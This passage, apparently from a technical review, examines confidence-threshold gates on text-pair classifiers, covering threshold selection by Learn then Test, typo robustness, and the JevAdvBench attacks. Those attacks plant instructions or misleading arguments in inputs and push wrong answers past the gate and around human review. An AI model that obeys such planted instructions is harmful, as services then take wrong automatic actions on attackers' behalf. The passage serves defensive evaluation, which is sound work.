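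| Difficulty-score calibrator | Labelled held-out pairs from the same source | Scoring held-out pairs during training; a random forest | AURC better by 15.81% on SNLI and 6.19% on MRPC | AURC better by 5.64% on the Stress Test; no test on HANS, ANLI or PAWS |
| Calibrator with data from another source | 2,000 labelled questions from each of two sources, including those for tuning | A random forest | Hardly any gain on SQuAD alone | None; coverage at 80% accuracy from 48% to 56% on mixed sources |
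| Reaction to distractors | 200 labelled examples per task | Two more runs per NLI input | MNLI ECE unchanged for Llama, from 0.294 to 0.064–0.110 for Qwen | None on HANS, ANLI or PAWS |
| Adversarial calibration training with certificates | None | Further adversarial training; 100,000 noisy copies per image | No test on text | Small changes to images only |

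## Audits of systems that act above a confidence threshold

Some services act on decisions about pairs of texts without human review. A program that answers questions from retrieved documents can check each claim in its answer against the source. This is NLI with two labels, because the source either supports the claim or does not. A question site or help desk can merge a new question or ticket with an older one when a classifier considers them duplicates. Such services often use a confidence gate, acting automatically on decisions with confidence above a threshold and sending the rest to a person or another model.

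Outsiders often write part of the input, such as web pages used as sources or the questions and tickets that users submit. Someone who wants a false claim approved, or a complaint closed as a duplicate, has a reason to look for wording that misleads the classifier.

The most detailed audits of confidence gates use other classification tasks, such as sorting support messages or recognising commands to a voice assistant, so their percentages don't apply directly to NLI or duplicate detection. The statistics of choosing a threshold carry over, because they depend only on the confidence scores and on which answers are right. The risk that someone who writes part of the input can search for a confident error also carries over. Much of this work tests Jev, the typed decision model whose confidence scores ranked its ANLI answers much better than chance.

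### What a gate achieves on ordinary traffic

Confidence gates remove many errors on ordinary inputs. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) tested Jev on 495 claims that people had labelled as supported or not supported by a source text. When Jev answered every claim, it approved 23.2% of the unsupported ones. When it answered 56% of the claims, it approved 10.7% of the unsupported ones it answered, and when it answered 35%, it approved 2.1%.

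Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, measured how many reviews it takes to avoid an error. Jev chose among five possible meanings of a Portuguese command to a voice assistant and made 53 errors in 1,000 answers. Sending the least confident 10% of answers to a person would avoid 32 of these errors, at about three reviews each. The next 10% would take about six reviews per avoided error, and reducing coverage below 80% would avoid almost no more errors. Four of the errors had a reported probability of 1.00, so no threshold can separate them from Jev's most confident correct answers.

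Sending uncertain answers to a stronger model may help less than sending them to a person. Do Rosario and Atef passed Jev's less confident claims to GPT-6 Astra, a much more expensive model from OpenAI. The combination was about as accurate as Astra alone and cost a third as much, but passing on the same share of claims at random worked just as well. One reason is that Jev's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones only moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.72. Another is that both models were wrong on 66 claims, three times as many as expected if their errors were independent. *Typed Decision Models* describes a study of grading tasks in which other language models judged the cases where Jev was most confidently wrong, and 96% of their verdicts gave the same wrong answer.

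### Setting a threshold for a target accuracy

A service usually sets its confidence threshold to reach a target, such as 95% of its automatic answers being right. Brom and Weigang, who call such a target a promise, compared several ways of choosing a threshold that meets it. The obvious way is to label a sample of inputs and take the lowest threshold at which at least 95% of the accepted answers are right. When the target is demanding, this point estimate misses it about half the time. The chosen threshold only just reaches 95% on the sample, so the true accuracy is close to 95% and about as likely to be below it as above.

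A method called Learn then Test requires stronger evidence:

1. Choose a target accuracy, such as 95%, and an acceptable chance of missing it, such as 5%.
2. Label a sample of inputs and list the thresholds to test, starting with the strictest.
3. At the first threshold, count the n answers it accepts and the c of them that are right. Then calculate how likely a gate with a true accuracy of exactly 95% would be to get at least c right out of n.
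4. If this probability is 5% or less, the threshold passes. Move on to the next lower one.
5. Stop at the first threshold that fails, and use the last one that passed.

The probability in the third step comes from the binomial distribution:

p = P(Binomial(n, 0.95) ≥ c)

Suppose the target is 95% and a threshold accepts 200 answers. The threshold passes with four errors (p = 2.6%) but fails with five (p = 6.2%), although the point estimate would meet the target with up to ten. Even with no errors, a threshold needs at least 59 accepted answers to pass at a target of 95%, and 299 at 99%, so the procedure skips the strictest thresholds if they accept fewer than that.

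Testing many thresholds normally increases the chance that a bad one passes by luck. The fixed order prevents this because the procedure can end on a threshold that misses the target only if the first such threshold it tests passes, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

Brom and Weigang ran 190 evaluations with different models, datasets, languages and accuracy targets. In each one, they drew thousands of samples from a set of labelled items, chose a threshold from each sample, and measured the accuracy above that threshold on the whole set. A method failed an evaluation if accuracy was below the target for clearly more than 5% of the samples. The point estimate failed in 147 of the 190 evaluations, and Learn then Test failed in none.

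The next table gives the results for Jev on voice commands, with 1,000 labelled items per sample.

| Target | Language | Point estimate: samples that missed the target | Point estimate: mean coverage | Learn then Test: samples that missed the target | Learn then Test: mean coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Portuguese | 38.6% | 84.8% | 1.4% | 33.8% |
| 99% | English | 48.7% | 88.0% | 1.7% | 44.7% |
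| 95% | Portuguese | 41.6% | 99.3% | 2.9% | 97.4% |
| 95% | English | 0% | 99.9% | 0% | 99.4% |

At a target of 95%, the guarantee barely reduces coverage. At 99%, it reduces coverage by about half, partly because Jev rounds its probabilities to two decimals. In Portuguese, 728 of 1,000 answers had a reported probability of 1.00, and four of those were wrong, but Learn then Test allows at most two errors among 728 accepted answers at the 99% target. In many samples no threshold passes, and the gate then sends everything to a person.

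The guarantee also depends on exchangeability, the assumption from the theory section that new inputs resemble the labelled ones. When Brom and Weigang applied the thresholds to about 3,000 further commands per language from the same dataset, the Learn then Test guarantee held in four of six cases. The worse of the two failures involved a fine-tuned version of Laya, an open decision model. Its accuracy was one percentage point lower on the new commands, and 30% of the thresholds chosen for a 99% target missed it.

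### Typing errors and adversarial typos

Ordinary typing errors can break a guarantee made on clean text. Brom and Weigang chose thresholds using clean commands, then applied them to commands with typos in 10% of the words, some neighbouring words swapped, and no capitals, punctuation or accents.

| Model | Language | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, with errors | Samples that missed the 95% target, clean | Samples that missed it, with errors |
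|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | Portuguese | 95.0% | 93.9% | 0% | 15% |
| Jev | English | 96.1% | 94.8% | 0% | 75% |
| Laya, fine-tuned | Portuguese | 97.3% | 93.9% | 0% | 100% |
| Laya, fine-tuned | English | 97.3% | 93.9% | 0% | 97% |

The last two columns are for a Bayesian variant of Learn then Test, but the original method failed in the same way. A small loss of accuracy matters so much because the thresholds left little room for it. In English, Jev accepted more than 99% of clean commands and was right on 96.2% of those, so its accuracy could fall by only 1.2 points before it missed the target.

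The same happened when Brom and Weigang set a threshold in English and applied it to the same commands in 51 other languages and regional varieties. Jev reached the promised 95% in only eight of them, although its calibration error stayed low in all 51. For Laya, they reduced the accuracy lost to typing errors by adding such errors to half of its training data. In Portuguese, this recovered about half of the lost accuracy without lowering accuracy on clean text.

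Typos chosen by an attacker do much more harm than random ones. Brom and Weigang searched for the single typo that most reduced the fine-tuned Laya's confidence in its original answer, then added a second and a third. One typo changed the answer on 27.5% of 200 Portuguese commands, and three changed it on 77.5%. In English, changing "open temperature" to "open temprature" made the model classify a weather query as a request to play music. High confidence did not prevent these errors, as the median confidence before the attack was 0.9999 among the answers that changed.

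A gate would stop these errors only if the model's confidence after the attack fell below the threshold. Brom and Weigang report that confidence for only three examples (0.33, 0.90 and 0.92). A threshold of 0.95 would reject all three, and a threshold of 0.8 would accept two. But a gate set for 95% accuracy on clean text accepts nearly every command from this model, so its threshold must be low. If every changed answer was right before the attack, about 70% of the answers are still right after one typo. To keep the accepted answers 95% accurate, the gate would have to reject at least 87% of the changed ones, even if it accepted no other errors.

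### Attacks on a gate in JevAdvBench

*JevAdvBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests Jev against a more determined attacker. It has 862 questions from 71 scenarios, such as sorting support tickets, moderating posts and checking the actions of an AI agent. For most attacks, a language model proposed edits to a question, Jev answered the edited versions, and Jev's probabilities guided the next round of edits. Some edits reworded or reordered the material, while others added arguments for a wrong answer or planted an instruction. The same language model then reviewed the edited questions to remove any whose correct answer had changed, and a second model confirmed many of the removals. This left 5,586 edited questions.

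The attacks changed 46.3% of Jev's correct answers. Repeating an unedited question produced a wrong answer only 0.17% of the time.

Hu and colleagues then applied a gate with a confidence threshold of 0.8, using only questions that Jev had answered correctly with at least that confidence before the attack. When they repeated these questions unedited, the gate accepted 99.4% of the answers, and none of those was wrong. On the edited versions, it accepted 58.7% of the answers, and 23.5% of those were wrong. Thus 13.8% of the edited questions (0.587 × 0.235) led to a wrong automatic action, and a person would have had to handle another 41.3%.

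A threshold of 0.99 reduced the risk but did not remove it. Under attack, coverage was 37.7% and selective risk was 7.9%, so about 3% of attacked requests still led to a wrong action. A calibrated model would have a selective risk of at most 1% at this threshold. The results at the two thresholds come from somewhat different sets of questions, because each set includes only questions that Jev had answered with confidence above that threshold before the attack.

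Coverage and selective risk, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, depended heavily on the kind of edit. Rewordings, which most resemble the synonym and typo attacks on NLI, left coverage between 73% and 86% and selective risk between 0.5% and 10%. When the edits added arguments or misleading background, coverage was between 33% and 42% and selective risk between 41% and 82%. When they planted instructions in the input, selective risk was above 95%. An attacker has little room for such additions in the two short questions that a duplicate detector compares, but plenty in the whole web pages that a claim checker reads.

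These figures could be too low for an attacker who knows about the confidence threshold, because the search stopped once the answer was wrong by a modest margin (about 0.1 in probability on multiple-choice questions) and did not continue until the wrong answer passed the threshold. *Typed Decision Models* describes a separate attack in which added context led Jev to assign a probability of at least 0.7 to a wrong option in 45% of the decisions it had initially made correctly.

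The figures could also be too high, because the reviewers may have missed some edits that changed the correct answer. When another language model judged 50 of the successful attacks, it agreed with the strict stage of the review on only 74% of them.

The gate results leave out yes-or-no questions, for which Jev returns a probability but no separate confidence score. Duplicate detection would normally be posed as a yes-or-no question. Such questions do not appear safer, since the attacks changed 52% of Jev's correct answers to them, compared with 40% for multiple-choice questions.

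Hu and colleagues also sent the edited questions to other decision models, without searching for new edits. The table shows Jev and the eight open models in their main comparison.

| Model | Accuracy before attack | Coverage under attack | Selective risk under attack | Attacked requests that led to a wrong action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kev-4B | 83.5% | 51.0% | 4.8% | 2.5% |
| Von 1.3 | 55.3% | 49.8% | 8.8% | 4.4% |
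| jevhome-E | 48.5% | 54.5% | 9.1% | 5.0% |
| CLM v0.1 | 51.3% | 77.6% | 8.1% | 6.3% |
| Jev | 92.9% | 58.7% | 23.5% | 13.8% |
| StartLux 4B-Instant | 90.4% | 70.7% | 25.3% | 17.9% |
| Open-Jev-9B | 79.6% | 72.2% | 28.5% | 20.6% |
| jevhome-ettin-1b | 64.7% | 67.2% | 35.7% | 24.0% |
| Decider-4B v2.1 | 86.1% | 78.5% | 42.5% | 33.3% |

Three of the four models with the lowest risk are wrong on about half of the ordinary questions, which makes them poor choices for most services. Kev-4B is the exception, though under attack it leaves half of the answers to a person. Its advantage over Jev may be smaller than it looks, because the search targeted only Jev. A threshold of 0.8 may also be stricter for one model than another, so comparing their risks at equal coverage would be fairer.

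Extra calibration training did not help in the one pair of models that differed only in that training. Selective risk under attack was 29.4% without it and 29.3% with it.

### When only part of the traffic is adversarial

Most services receive a mixture of ordinary and adversarial inputs. If a is the adversarial share of the traffic, the JevAdvBench figures for a threshold of 0.8 give the overall selective risk:

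risk(a) = (a × 0.587 × 0.235) / ((1 − a) × 0.994 + a × 0.587)

The numerator is the share of all requests that lead to a wrong action, and the denominator is the share that the gate accepts. For a = 10%, the ratio is 0.0138 / 0.953, or about 1.4%.

This calculation assumes that ordinary requests are like the unedited questions in the gate test, which Jev had already answered correctly and confidently, so they produce no errors and few reviews. It also assumes that the adversarial requests have the same mix of attacks as JevAdvBench and that the attacker sends each edited input once. Each of the last two columns of the table changes one assumption.

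| Adversarial share | Requests sent to a person | Overall selective risk | Risk if 1% of accepted ordinary answers are wrong | Risk if the attacker sends only inputs known to succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.6% | 0% | 1.0% | 0% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 0.1% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 4.7% | 1.4% | 2.4% | 10.1% |
| 50% | 21% | 8.7% | 9.4% | 50.2% |

Under the original assumptions, the overall risk stays below 1% until about 7% of traffic is adversarial. A service that is attacked only occasionally could therefore report a low error rate even if many attacks succeed.

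The last column is more realistic for a persistent attacker. JevAdvBench assumes that the attacker can see Jev's answers and confidence scores, so they could submit only the edits that produce a wrong answer above the threshold. Every adversarial request then leads to a wrong action, and the overall risk is about equal to the adversarial share of the traffic. These requests also avoid human review, because their confidence scores are above the threshold.

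### Consequences for running a gate

Operators should test their confidence threshold on adversarial inputs for their own task and count the wrong answers that pass it. The rate at which attacks change answers is a poor substitute for this count. In JevAdvBench, attacks changed 42% of Kev-4B's correct answers and 39% of StartLux 4B-Instant's, but led to a wrong automatic action in 2.5% of requests for Kev-4B and 17.9% for StartLux 4B-Instant. For a duplicate detector, a good test would include PAWS-like pairs and a search that continues until a wrong answer passes the threshold.

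Coverage and selective risk are informative only when both are reported for each task. In *Jev-ToM*, Chung, Chan and colleagues (2026) applied a confidence threshold of 0.90 to Jev's answers on nine tests of reasoning about what other people know, believe and want. Jev's coverage was about 47% on two of the tests, but 1.8% of the accepted answers were wrong on one and 34.9% on the other.

Reviewer capacity has to allow for attacks as well as ordinary uncertainty. For a service with 10,000 requests a day, the shares in the table imply about 60 reviews without an attack, 470 when a tenth of the traffic is adversarial and 2,100 when half of it is. The real numbers would be higher, because the calculation leaves out ordinary requests on which Jev is unsure. An attacker may also try to overload the reviewers, and lowering the threshold to clear the queue would then let more wrong answers through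 during the attack. Limiting repeated submissions would help, but the limit would have to be strict, because successful attacks that added arguments or instructions to the input needed a median of only 24 queries.

Thresholds need regular checks on current traffic. Brom and Weigang simulated streams of voice commands whose request types changed partway through. When the new requests included topics missing from the model's training data, a gate that was never updated missed its 95% target in 94% of the later windows of 500 items. Rerunning Learn then Test in every window reduced this to 37%, but people had to label 302 of every 1,000 items. When typing errors rose and fell in a regular cycle, rerunning it in every window missed the target in fewer than 1% of windows and required 334 labels per 1,000 items.

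These labels came from the answers below the threshold and from a random 5% of the answers above it. Without the random checks, reviewers would never see confident errors. But the checks are slow to reveal an attack. When a tenth of the traffic is adversarial and the overall risk is 1.4%, checking 5% of 1,000 automatic answers would find fewer than one error on average. Checking more of the answers that rely on text from outsiders would find such errors sooner.

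Confidence alone should not authorise an action that is expensive or hard to undo. Hu and colleagues cite an example from the Jev maker's documentation in which a bank automatically approves a transfer if confidence is above 0.9. Under attack, confidence no longer indicates how likely the answer is to be right, so the bank cannot use it to weigh the cost of a mistake against the cost of a review. A transfer should also depend on something the person requesting it cannot write, such as a limit on the amount or approval by a member of staff. A help desk can take more risk with duplicates if it links the two tickets and keeps both open, because a wrong link is easy to reverse. Automatically closing one would need a further check.
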